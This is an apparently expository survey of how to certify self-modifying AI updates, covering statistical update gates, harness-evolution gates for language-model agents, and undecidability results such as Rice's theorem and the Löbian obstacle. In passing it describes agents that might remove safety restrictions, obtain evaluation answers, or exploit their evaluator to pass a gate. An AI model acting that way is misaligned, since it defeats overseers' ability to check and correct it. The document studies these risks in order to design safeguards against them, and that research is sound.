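The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) expects evidence that a system performs safely within a declared range of operating conditions. This includes robustness tests, monitoring in use and control over which version is installed. The amount of evidence depends on the risk, and EASA does not ask for formal proof. Its detailed specifications for AI, published in November 2025, are still a proposal. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to specific areas of aviation.

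EASA also holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it, and it expects developers to show that their data are representative. The guarantee from a certified box, by contrast, does not depend on the new data. A developer could use it to show that an update preserves a stated minimum on the old task, but would still need evidence about the data to show that the model had learned the new task properly.

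## Updates accepted or rejected one at a time

A certified box excludes every update outside it, even a good one, and provides no evidence that an update inside it is an improvement. A developer can instead judge each proposed update as it arrives and install it only if a proof or statistical test provides enough evidence in its favour.

### What a Gödel machine must prove

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires a proof. One part of its initial code acts on the world, and another searches for proofs about the machine itself. The machine may rewrite any of this code, including the proof search, once it has proved a *target theorem*:

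utility of switching to the new code at time t > utility of keeping the current code at time t.

Keeping the current code means continuing the search, so the right-hand side already accounts for any better rewrite the machine might find later. If waiting were worth more, the theorem would be false, and a machine with consistent axioms could not prove it. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal.

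The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, the costs and rewards, the ways the environment may respond, and the utility function. Some proofs are easy. For example, if a rewrite doubles the speed of a routine in the proof search and takes almost no time to install, the machine can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile without calculating the utility with or without it. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements can't be proved from the machine's axioms, so the machine may have to ignore real improvements.

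A more practical problem for learned systems is proving that an update improves them. Suppose training changes a million weights in an agent that manages a company's files. Whether the new weights are better depends on what users will ask for and how the network will respond. Nobody has precise axioms for the users, and the available bounds on large networks are too loose to determine the network's responses. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that Schmidhuber's framework allows for uncertainty through probabilistic models. The model and the proof are still hard to obtain.

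### A confidence bound instead of a proof

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use a statistical bound instead. Their method estimates a new policy's performance from records of an old one, computes a lower confidence bound, and installs the new policy only if the bound exceeds a threshold. If no candidate passes this test, the method keeps the old policy and returns "no solution found".

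The estimate reweights the records. Suppose the old policy chooses between methods A and B with equal probability, and the new one would choose A 80 percent of the time. Each record of A then counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each record of B counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. If A succeeds in 70 percent of cases and B in 50 percent, the weighted average is 66 percent, the new policy's true success rate, compared with 60 percent for the old policy.

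With 1,000 records and an estimate of 66 percent, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent lower bound of 59.8 percent. A developer who requires at least 60 percent would have to reject the new policy, even though it is better. With 10,000 records, the bound rises to 64 percent and the developer can accept it.

Long tasks are harder because the weights multiply. If each record contains ten such choices, a single record can have a weight of 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, which makes this simple bound useless. Tighter inequalities help, but records of an old policy are always weak evidence about actions it rarely took.

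### How small errors add up

If 40 useless updates each have an independent 5 percent chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 87 percent.

A system can also deteriorate even when every individual test result is correct. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied this for software that its makers update under a plan agreed with the FDA. Their simulated program classified patients as ill or healthy. An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of ill patients detected) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose.

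In one simulation, each update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which one fell. Each new model was acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After 20 updates, both would be 12.5 points lower. Drug-trial researchers call this kind of decline *bio-creep*.

The decline occurred consistently when the rule compared each model only with the last one approved. Comparing each new model with every model approved so far prevents the decline. With exact measurements, this rule would reject the second update, because the updated model is worse than the original on both measures. If new models are compared only with the original, a program that has improved a lot could lose all its gains. In a simulation where the proposed models alternately improved and worsened, comparing only with the original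 performed about as badly as approving everything.

Feng and colleagues also limit the expected number of bad approvals in any window of 15 time steps to 0.2. Each test uses part of this allowance, which becomes available again when the test drops out of the window. If the window is infinite, the used allowance never becomes available again, so later tests have to be stricter and stricter, which statisticians call *alpha-death*.

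### An error budget for the whole sequence

The Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues sets a limit δ on the probability of ever accepting an update that is not an improvement. As they acknowledge, the statistical tools are established, and Feng and colleagues had already proposed statistical approval of lasting updates.

Let U be a system's average score on a fixed distribution of test cases, with each score between 0 and 1. At attempt k, the gate compares a candidate with the current system and may install the candidate. The gate fixes an error level α(k) before receiving any test results for this attempt. If the candidate's U is no higher than the current system's, the probability that the test accepts the candidate, given everything that happened earlier, must be at most α(k).

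The probability that at least one of several events occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(any bad acceptance) ≤ α(1) + α(2) + α(3) + … ≤ δ,

provided that the levels add up to at most δ. The attempts need not be independent, so earlier results may influence later proposals. If U stays the same throughout and nothing else changes the system, then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted update raises U and the score never falls.

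One suitable choice is α(k) = δ/[k(k + 1)]. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1), all terms but the first cancel and the levels add up to δ. With δ = 0.05, the level is 0.025 at the first attempt, 0.0083 at the second and 0.00045 at the tenth. Failed attempts count toward k, so they also use up part of δ.

Stricter levels require more data. Suppose the gate tests both systems on n cases and averages the differences in score, which lie between −1 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can accept when this average exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). If the true gain is μ, the average falls below μ − √(2 ln(1/β)/n) with probability at most β. The gate therefore accepts a real improvement with probability at least 1 − β if

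n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

For a gain of 0.05 and a 90 percent chance of acceptance, about 9,460 cases are enough at the first attempt, 14,730 at the tenth and 20,100 at the hundredth. The number of cases needed grows slowly with the number of attempts, but it depends much more on the size of the gain. A gain of 0.01 requires 25 times as many cases, or about 236,000 at the first attempt. These numbers are sufficient for this test, and a better test may need fewer cases.

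If the number of cases per attempt never grows, progress eventually stops, because limited evidence can make a good candidate only a limited number of times more likely to be accepted than a useless one. Wu and colleagues prove that the expected number of acceptances is then finite, but their bound is far too large to predict when the last one will occur. A developer can avoid the stall by increasing the number of cases over successive attempts, but resetting the budget would forfeit the lifetime guarantee.

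### What the gate gains and costs

Wu and colleagues first tested the gate on a small problem with known answers. The system had to choose how finely to divide an interval when computing 36 integrals numerically, and its score was the share computed within a set tolerance. Each of 2,000 runs contained 40 proposals. A quick screening on eight comparisons filtered the proposals, and under the stricter rules those that passed then went through a confirmation test. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 0.001.

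| Rule | Runs with a bad acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Confirmation, 5% error allowed per test | none observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Confirmation, 5% error budget for the run | none observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | none | 47.2% | 0 |

The gate with an error budget avoided all observed bad acceptances but needed about 8.9 times as many comparisons as screening alone. The per-test rule did equally well with slightly fewer comparisons, so this experiment shows a benefit from confirmation but not from the error budget. With a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone made no mistakes and reached the same final score, so confirmation only added comparisons.

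The two confirmation rules did give different results in simulations where updates had random gains and losses. The gate accepted bad updates in 0.15 to 0.20 percent of runs with the budget and 3.35 to 3.95 percent without it. The second range is far below 87 percent because screening removed most useless candidates and the tests' error rate was below the allowed limit. Nearly all the additional bad updates accepted without the budget had no effect, and harmful ones were very rarely accepted under either rule. The budget also blocked useful updates. When the largest possible gain was 0.10, the gate accepted an average of 0.32 improvements per run with the budget and 1.30 without it.

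The loss of power grows with each attempt if the sample size is capped. For a gain of 0.10 and at most 512 cases, a constant 5 percent level gives a 28.7 percent chance that confirmation accepts the update. With the budget, the chance is 23.6 percent at the first attempt, 4.6 percent at the tenth and 1.0 percent at the fortieth. A better test could raise these chances, but no test with this cap could exceed 14.6 percent at the tenth attempt.

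Wu and colleagues also ran the gate on an image classifier trained on 100 categories from ImageNet. In each of two attempts, they trained three versions with different learning rates, chose the one that performed best on development images, and compared it with the current model on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool.

The first candidate was right where the current model was wrong in 3,941 draws, and the reverse happened in 954, a gain of 11.9 percentage points, and the gate installed it. The second candidate, trained from the newly installed model, had gained 0.4 points on the development images, but in the confirmation test the same two counts were 401 and 405, so the gate rejected it. On a final set of images, its accuracy was only 0.04 points higher than the installed model's.

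Each confirmation took about half a minute, while all the training took more than four hours. Testing can be quick when a case is a single image, but a case for a software agent may take many minutes. A per-test rule would have led to the same two decisions, and two attempts are too few to measure how often the gate makes wrong decisions over a long sequence.

### What the system must not change

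The guarantee depends on a fixed objective. If the scoring rule changes between attempts, each update can be an improvement under the current rule while the system gets worse under the original one. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) therefore treats edits to an agent's guidance differently from edits to the evaluator that defines a correct answer. Its software considers an evaluator edit only when the local evaluator gives a different result from the real-world one.

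The developer must also freeze the candidate before drawing fresh test cases, because a candidate chosen for its results on those cases may just have been lucky. A gate can draw repeatedly from the same pool of images, as in the ImageNet run, but the guarantee then covers accuracy only on that pool, not on new images. Even a correct series of tests may lose its guarantee if the population changes over time. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the earlier approval rules control errors only when all the data come from the same distribution.

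Finally, the system must not be able to alter the gate. Wu and colleagues place the evaluator, the test data, the test code and the budget record in a protected layer. The record must survive crashes, because a restart that reset the attempt counter to 1 would let the system use the same budget twice. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) warns that an agent that edits its own software may remove safety restrictions or find a way to obtain the answers during evaluation. It recommends keeping safeguards where the agent cannot edit them.

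### Gates for language-model agents

Most such work on language models keeps the weights fixed and changes the *harness*, meaning the prompts, code and tools around the model. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine to test proposed harness edits. The gate can check its evidence after every round, and the error level for the kth attempt shrinks more slowly in the long run than δ/[k(k + 1)]. At the thousandth attempt, it is about six times as high for the same total error budget.

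An edit can also change the situations in which the agent is later judged. Sengupta subtracts a correction for this from the lower confidence bound, but the size of the correction depends on a constant that nobody can estimate reliably during use. Sengupta leaves open whether the combined system is safe. The gate admits an edit if the corrected bound is no lower than a small negative tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01, it could in principle accept 20 edits that each lower the score by 0.01, which is the slow decline that Feng and colleagues describe.

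The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. In the run that tested it alone, on 52 software-repair problems, it accepted no edits. Sengupta switched it off in the full system because a round with the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 for everything else. The run with the gate alone solved 36 problems, while a control run with effectively the same configuration solved 29. This seven-problem gap is larger than the five-problem gain reported for the full system, so single runs are too noisy to show which parts help.

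Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, an updated version of a paper known as Safe Harness, separate the tasks an agent fails from those it already handles. Let Z be the share of failures, L the contribution of gains on failed tasks to the overall score, and D the average size of the changes on the other tasks. The overall gain is then at least

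L − (1 − Z)D,

because in the worst case every change on the other tasks is a loss. Suppose an agent fails 20 percent of its tasks and an edit fixes a quarter of them, so L = 0.05. If D is at most 0.04, the overall gain is at least 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.018. If D could be 0.07, the bound would be negative and the gate would have to reject the edit. The full rule also subtracts allowances for errors in estimating each quantity, and over many updates the guaranteed gains add up if the error probabilities stay within a total budget.

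This rule can't approve any improvement once the agent's failure rate is low enough. If every task is either a success or a failure and the rule allows D up to 0.04, this happens below a failure rate of about 3.8 percent, because fixing every remaining failure would not offset the assumed losses. Cai and colleagues can approve improvements beyond this point by measuring each edit's actual losses, but they prove that the worst-case number of evaluations must grow at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

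In their experiment on data-science programming, a language model proposed 288 edits and the gate approved two. Repeated tests on separate tasks suggested, with large uncertainty, that 26 to 39 percent of the edits met the target, depending on how the model generated them. One rejected edit had an overall gain of at least 0.056 on those tasks, with joint 95 percent confidence across its bounds. The gate had only 48 validation tasks per setting, too few to confirm most real improvements.

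### Limiting what the system can become

A learner that keeps changing its own design can fit its test data too well. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that uses the sign of a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree lets it fit more complicated patterns. If the learner raises the degree whenever this improves the fit, it can eventually match any finite set of labels, including random ones, so a perfect fit is little evidence that it will do well on new data.

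The *VC dimension* measures this flexibility. It is the largest number of points to which a family of classifiers can assign every possible combination of two labels. Wang and colleagues prove that a learner can be guaranteed to learn from a fixed amount of data, whatever the distribution, if and only if the set of all classifiers it could reach by changing itself has a finite VC dimension. A finite VC dimension for each version of the learner is not enough, because the VC dimension of all versions combined can still be infinite.

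The gate accepts a new version of the classifier only if it meets two conditions. It must belong to a family, fixed in advance, with a VC dimension of at most K, and its validation error must be at least 2ε + τ lower than the current version's. Here ε bounds the gap between validation error and true error for every classifier in the family. Each of the two validation errors can be off by at most ε, so the true error falls by at least τ.

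Because ε covers the whole family at once, the developer can reuse the same validation data to test any number of updates without shrinking error levels. The number of accepted updates is still limited. For example, if the error starts at 30 percent, the best classifier in the family has an error of 10 percent, and τ is 2 points, the gate can accept at most ten.

The drawback is that ε is large, roughly √(K/n) for n validation examples. With K = 1,000 and n = 100,000, ignoring constants, ε is 0.1, so an update would have to reduce the validation error by more than 20 percentage points. For a network with billions of weights, K would probably exceed the size of any validation set. The error budget of Wu and colleagues does not depend on any assumption about K, but it requires fresh evidence at every attempt.

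Wang and colleagues also consider a learner that is allowed to change the gate. Each change to the gate would need its own gate, which leads to a regress. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes that provably keep the limit on the family, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

### Testing the score and safety separately

All these gates test whether an average score improves, and, as with the certified boxes, the average can be good despite a rare disaster. An update that raises an agent's task completion from 70 to 76 percent would pass even if the updated agent deleted the backups in one run out of 1,000.

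Improving one safety measure can also worsen another. In tests reported in *SHE* (2026), automatic updates to two frameworks that protect agents could make attacks succeed less often but worsen safety behaviour when there was no attack, or usefulness during one. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that treating each update as a single unit hides which lasting changes matter for safety. For example, one update might add a tool that empties temporary folders, and a later one might label the backup folder as temporary. Neither change deletes anything by itself, but together they could delete the backups, so a safety test has to cover the whole updated system.

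A gate can require an update to pass two tests, one for a higher score and one for a harm rate below a fixed limit. The developer can run each test at the full error level α(k), because an update must pass both to be installed. An update that fails to improve the score passes the first test with probability at most α(k), and one that exceeds the harm limit passes the second with probability at most α(k), so an update with either fault is installed with probability at most α(k). If the original system meets the limit, then with probability at least 1 − δ every later version also meets it and every installed update improves the score.

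The safety limit should be an absolute number, because a rule that lets each version be slightly less safe than the last would allow the slow decline described earlier. A fixed limit still allows the harm rate to rise, but only up to that limit.

The safety test may need more data than the score test. To show that an update deletes the backups in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs, the gate needs about 3,700 runs without a deletion at the first attempt and 7,700 at the tenth. Lowering the limit to one in a million raises these numbers to 3.7 million and 7.7 million. The runs must also resemble real use, and an attacker can prevent that.

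Where a proof is available, it can replace the statistical safety test. The gate could check that the new weights lie inside a certified box, or that the program blocking dangerous commands is unchanged. This check has no sampling error, so it uses none of the budget and the developer can repeat it for any number of updates. The statistical test then only has to show that the update is an improvement, and a mistake in that test hurts performance but doesn't breach the certified safety property.

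## Why no general procedure can certify every safe system

Statistical gates and certified boxes both turn away some good updates. A single automatic procedure that approved every safe system and no unsafe one would be better than either. No such procedure can exist if four premises hold together:

1. The system can run any program, with no limit on time or memory.
2. Safety depends only on what a program does, not on how its text is written, and some programs are safe while others are not.
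3. The verifier always halts with an answer.
4. The verifier is both sound and complete.

Developers can usually give up at least one of these premises, and every certificate described so far does so.

### An update that is good only if the gate rejects it

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves the contradiction for update gates, using a simple score. A program scores 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program p outputs 0, so it scores 0. A gate V receives p and a candidate q, and must accept q exactly when q scores higher than p.

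Let q be the program that runs V on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if V accepts and 1 if V rejects.

- If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no improvement, so V is not sound.
- If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is not complete.

V always halts, so one of these must happen, and no gate can be both sound and complete.

The program q must have access to its own text. By Kleene's recursion theorem, for any mechanical way of rewriting programs, some program behaves exactly like its own rewritten version. Here the rewriting turns any program e into "run V on p and e, then do the opposite", so the theorem guarantees that q exists.

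The same argument applies to safety. Suppose a verifier must approve exactly the programs that never delete the backups. A program could run the verifier on its own text, delete the backups if the verifier approves, and otherwise do nothing. The verifier would be wrong to approve this program, because it would then delete the backups, and wrong to reject it, because it would then do nothing.

Rice proved in 1953 that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others lack it, then no procedure that always halts can decide for every program whether it has that property. For a fixed p, "scores higher than p" is such a property, and Moser and colleagues acknowledge that in that case their theorem is close to a restatement of Rice's. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that uses a given gate's verdict to defeat it, much as a model might learn to exploit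 its evaluator.

### Searching, randomising and hiding the gate

Moser and colleagues show that no gate can always pick out an improvement from a list that contains one, even if it can read the code of the program that generates the list and doesn't have to judge every candidate. In their counterexample, the generator's first proposal outputs 0 if the gate selects it and 1 if it doesn't, and every other proposal is a copy of the current program. If the gate selects the first proposal, it has chosen a program that is no better than the current one. Otherwise, the first proposal is the only improvement on the list, and the gate has missed it.

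Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose the gate flips coins, halts however they land, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 for each candidate. Each candidate then has only finitely many possible sequences of flips, so a deterministic program could run the gate on all of them and adopt the more probable answer, which would always be right. That program would be the sound and complete gate that the theorem rules out. The statistical gates in the previous section don't conflict with this result, because they put no limit on how often they reject a good update.

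Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for an attacker to write the candidate that defeats it, but the candidate still exists. An attacker who sees enough of the gate's decisions may also learn to predict them. The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, because a person is not a program that is certain to halt. This does not show that people would judge the updates correctly.

### Giving up completeness

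Most practical verifiers are sound but reject some safe systems. eBPF, which lets users add small programs to an operating system's kernel, accepts only programs that its verifier can prove safe. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine likewise installs only rewrites that it can prove useful.

Moser and colleagues prove that a gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements. A program can list every update that has a valid proof by trying all possible proofs in turn, but no program can list every true improvement, because that would require recognising every program that never outputs 1, including those that run forever.

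The safe programs that a verifier misses can be short. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. A sound verifier never certifies this program, so the search never succeeds and the program is safe. The program is only a fixed amount longer than the verifier. For four simple verifiers of 64 to 409 characters, the program was 938 to 949 characters longer.

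Programs like this are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step test missed 0.2 percent. No test of 128 steps or more missed any. However, random programs are a poor guide to what a capable model would write, particularly if its training rewarded it for passing the test.

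A gate also doesn't have to approve everything that is safe. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gate must admit from those it may admit. The gate is adequate if it can check whether a program is in some set that contains all the required programs and no unsafe ones. If a file-management agent needs only 50 kinds of command, a list of those commands is enough, however many other safe commands exist.

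### Letting the verifier run forever

A verifier that can search without limit can confirm some properties of a program but not others. If a program ever deletes backups, the verifier will eventually find this out by running it. But a program that has not deleted any after a million steps might still do so on the next one.

Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it would require proving the conjecture, which was still open in November 2026. The program passed every test, with runs of up to a million steps.

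If a system is required to eventually answer every request, even an unlimited search cannot confirm that it complies, because a later request could always go unanswered. The search cannot confirm a violation either, because a missing answer could always still arrive.

In general, unlimited search can confirm a requirement about visible behaviour only if a finite record of events is enough to show that the requirement is met. Pérez-Acle therefore recommends requiring a system to do something visible, such as publish a signed record before it acts, instead of forbidding an action.

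### Restricting the programs

In 2021 Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, because it might run an arbitrary program and then do something harmful. Predicting the harm would mean predicting whether that program halts, and no general method can do this for every program. This limit applies to methods that must handle arbitrary programs, but engineers certify particular ones.

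*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, replies that no procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, yet individual statements such as Pythagoras' theorem can be proved. Engineers can write programs that are easier to verify, and could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. CSER adds that such a system could still have unintended consequences that are hard to predict in practice.

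This is a good reply to the theorem, and the barrier certificates for controllers are examples of it. It applies less directly to coding agents, whose job is to write and run new programs. Developers can, however, change the conditions under which those programs run. If the operating system blocks the programs from writing to the backup folder, none of them can change the backups. Rice's theorem then no longer applies, because it concerns only properties that some programs have and others lack.

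A verifier can also rely on a program's text. If a language has only one instruction that deletes files, a program without that instruction is safe, and checking for it takes a single pass through the text. However, the verifier also rejects safe programs that contain the instruction but never execute it. Pérez-Acle measured this effect on small finite models of programs. The textual rule admitted 71.9 percent of safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five.

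### What a time limit restores

An exact gate is possible if the score counts only what happens within a time limit. Moser and colleagues set fixed limits on the number of candidates, the number of steps for generating each one, and the number of steps each program may run. The gate runs the current program and every candidate up to the run limit and returns the first candidate with a higher score. It always finishes, returns only candidates that improve the bounded score, and finds an improvement if the candidates include one.

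The earlier contradiction disappears because the gate runs longer than the programs it tests. A candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself runs out of time before it outputs anything, so it scores 0.

A faster checker would be vulnerable again, because a program could run the checker on itself, get the verdict early and do the opposite. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about programs limited to T steps must take roughly T steps on some of them. In the worst case, such a checker is therefore about as slow as running the program in a sandbox.

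Real computers are finite, but this helps little. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 10⁹⁰ possible states, and an exact checker for all programs of that size may need about as many steps.

A bounded score can also mislead a gate that makes no errors. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the bounded score rises every time while the true score falls. Take ten tasks and a program that solves all of them, but only after the time limit. Each update makes one slow solution fast and breaks another:

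| Updates installed | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This drift can occur without an adversary or a program that refers to itself. Comparing each version with all its predecessors prevents bio-creep but not this drift, because the latest version has the highest bounded score. Occasional tests with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of these tests.

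### Other impossibility results

Two further papers reach conclusions that sound broader. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers both fixed and self-modifying systems. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) covers single outputs. The table shows what each proof establishes, which is sometimes less than the paper's stated conclusion.

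| Result | Main premise | What the proof establishes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moser and colleagues | Unbounded programs and a gate that always halts | No gate accepts exactly the improvements | Gates that miss some improvements, or use a time limit |
| Pérez-Acle | Unbounded programs and checkable evidence for each approval | Every sound rulebook omits some safe programs | Lists that cover all the programs a gate must admit |
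| Gumbau Mezquita, fixed systems | One verifier for all behaviour, or for all finite environments | No such verifier is sound and complete | Proofs about particular systems and environments |
| Gumbau Mezquita, self-modifying systems | Updates that can turn a safe system into an unsafe one | No algorithm decides for every system whether an update changes its safety status | Restricted updates and proofs about particular systems |
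| Hasan | A sound proof system whose proofs a program can list | The system cannot prove that an output is both compliant and highly complex | Proofs that the output is compliant |

In 2025, Melo and colleagues proposed that developers build AI only from machines guaranteed to halt. Gumbau Mezquita replied with an argument about finite environments, based on Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. The argument shows that finiteness alone doesn't make a universal verifier possible. But a developer usually needs a guarantee for one known environment, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that a single finite structure can be checked, though this may be very slow.

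For self-modifying systems, Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to the property that a system and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe. The paper concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's example, "safe" means answering every input, and each modification leaves the system able to answer only input 0. If the current version is known to be safe, the next one certainly won't be. The property is undecidable in this example only because we may not know whether the current version is safe.

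Some update rules, such as one that installs whatever program the current system outputs, do make lasting safety undecidable even for systems known to be safe. But Gumbau Mezquita also concludes, too strongly, that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. Suppose version t of a system prints the number t and does nothing else. Its behaviour changes forever, yet it is easy to prove that no version touches the backups. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the developer limits which modifications are possible, and keeping the weights inside a certified box is one way to do that.

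The paper also argues that using one AI system to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would modify itself too. A small proof checker such as Lean's kernel is not that general and does not modify itself.

Hasan's argument uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. If a proof system could prove that some string had a complexity above a million bits, a short program could search for such a proof and print the string. The string would then have a short description, contradicting the proof. So every sound proof system has a complexity threshold, and it cannot prove that any string both complies with a policy and exceeds that threshold.

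Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all complex outputs that comply with the policy, but a verifier can certify compliance without proving anything about complexity. For example, if the policy forbids commands that contain the word "delete", a simple program can check every command, including a random string of a billion characters.

### Do safe systems have measure zero?

A set of parameter values has *measure zero* if a random draw has no chance of landing in it, as a dart has no chance of hitting an infinitely thin line. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, claims that the parameter values that keep a ReLU network safe under small changes to its inputs form such a set. If so, almost every training run would miss them.

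The proof starts from a safe network and its *safety margin*, the distance between its inputs and the boundary where its decisions change. Yao argues that an arbitrarily small change in the weights can always push this margin below the required minimum. This argument fails whenever the margin is larger than the minimum, because the margin varies continuously with the weights, as Yao states in the proof. All networks with sufficiently similar weights are then safe too, and together they fill a region of positive volume.

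The filter from the section on certified boxes is a counterexample. It blocks a command when wx is at least 1. It must block a harmful command with x = 0.8 and allow a harmless one with x = 0.4. Even if each x can shift by just under 0.1, every w between 1.43 and 2 handles both commands correctly.

The safe set shrinks to measure zero if the specification requires an exact value. If wx had to equal exactly 1.36 for the harmful command, only w = 1.7 would qualify. Allowing any tolerance would turn that point back into an interval. Safety specifications usually set limits instead of exact values, so a safe set of measure zero is unusual.

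In Yao's own simulation, 0.372 percent of 50,000 random linear policies, or about 186, had a hazard probability below 0.01. Such policies are rare, but if they formed a set of measure zero, random draws would essentially never find one. Training also searches for good policies instead of drawing them at random.

A separate counting argument in the paper assumes that only one function is safe. With ten binary inputs there are 1,024 cases and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to answer yes or no to all of them, so a single safe function would be one in about 10³⁰⁸. If safety requires a particular answer in only ten cases, about one function in 1,000 is safe. Yao also proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete. Like the NP-completeness of network verification, this result concerns only the worst case.

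### The Löbian obstacle

Another difficulty arises when a system has to approve its successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which describes tiling agents as agents that approve the construction of highly similar agents. The problem falls under what Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*.

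Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in a proof system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The argument runs as follows:

1. The agent can't predict the successor's actions individually, so it needs a general proof that they will all be safe.
2. From the successor's code, the agent can prove that the successor acts only when T proves the action safe.
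3. To conclude that the action really is safe, the agent must also prove in T that "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe", for every action the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves X, then X", T also proves X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives the theorem in this form for systems at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic.
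5. T would therefore prove that every possible action is safe, including deleting the backups. If T is sound, it can't do this, so the agent can't approve the successor.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to "if T proves L, then X". If T proves L, it also proves that it proves L, and from these two it proves X. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves X". Together with the theorem's assumption that T proves "if T proves X, then X", this gives "if T proves L, then X", which is equivalent to L. So T proves L, and therefore X.

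An agent could instead trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system. According to *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent can prove that another agent's conclusions are reliable only if the other's reasoning system is strictly weaker. Each generation would then be able to prove less than the one before, which is odd for a system meant to improve itself.

One way to avoid this is *parametric polymorphism*, which adds to the proof system a number κ whose value no agent ever learns. Roughly, κ drops by one each time an agent trusts a successor's proof. *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* explains that an agent can always approve another successor because it never discovers anything about κ. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) uses a related idea. Its agents all share one formal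 system but apply slightly different standards of proof. These standards are effectively equivalent because they have no definite values.

Weakening the rules of trust can cause a different failure, the *procrastination paradox*. An agent that must eventually press a button can delay because it trusts its successor to press it. The successor reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a dilemma in which the strongest fixes lead to inconsistency and weaker ones can permit endless delay. According to *Vingean Reflection*, parametric polymorphism and a method called the consistency waterfall avoid both problems, but researchers don't regard either as the final answer.

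Others change the logic or stop requiring proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would preserve their properties over time.

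Developers can also avoid the obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the part of the system that changes. A comment on *Seeking collaborators*, a post about tiling research, suggests assuming such a "fixed meta level". The developers, not the agent, then take responsibility for trusting T. The agent only has to prove that its successor will act only on approved proofs, which follows from the successor's code and doesn't require step 3. However, no update can strengthen the proof system, and every successor inherits any flaw in the checker.

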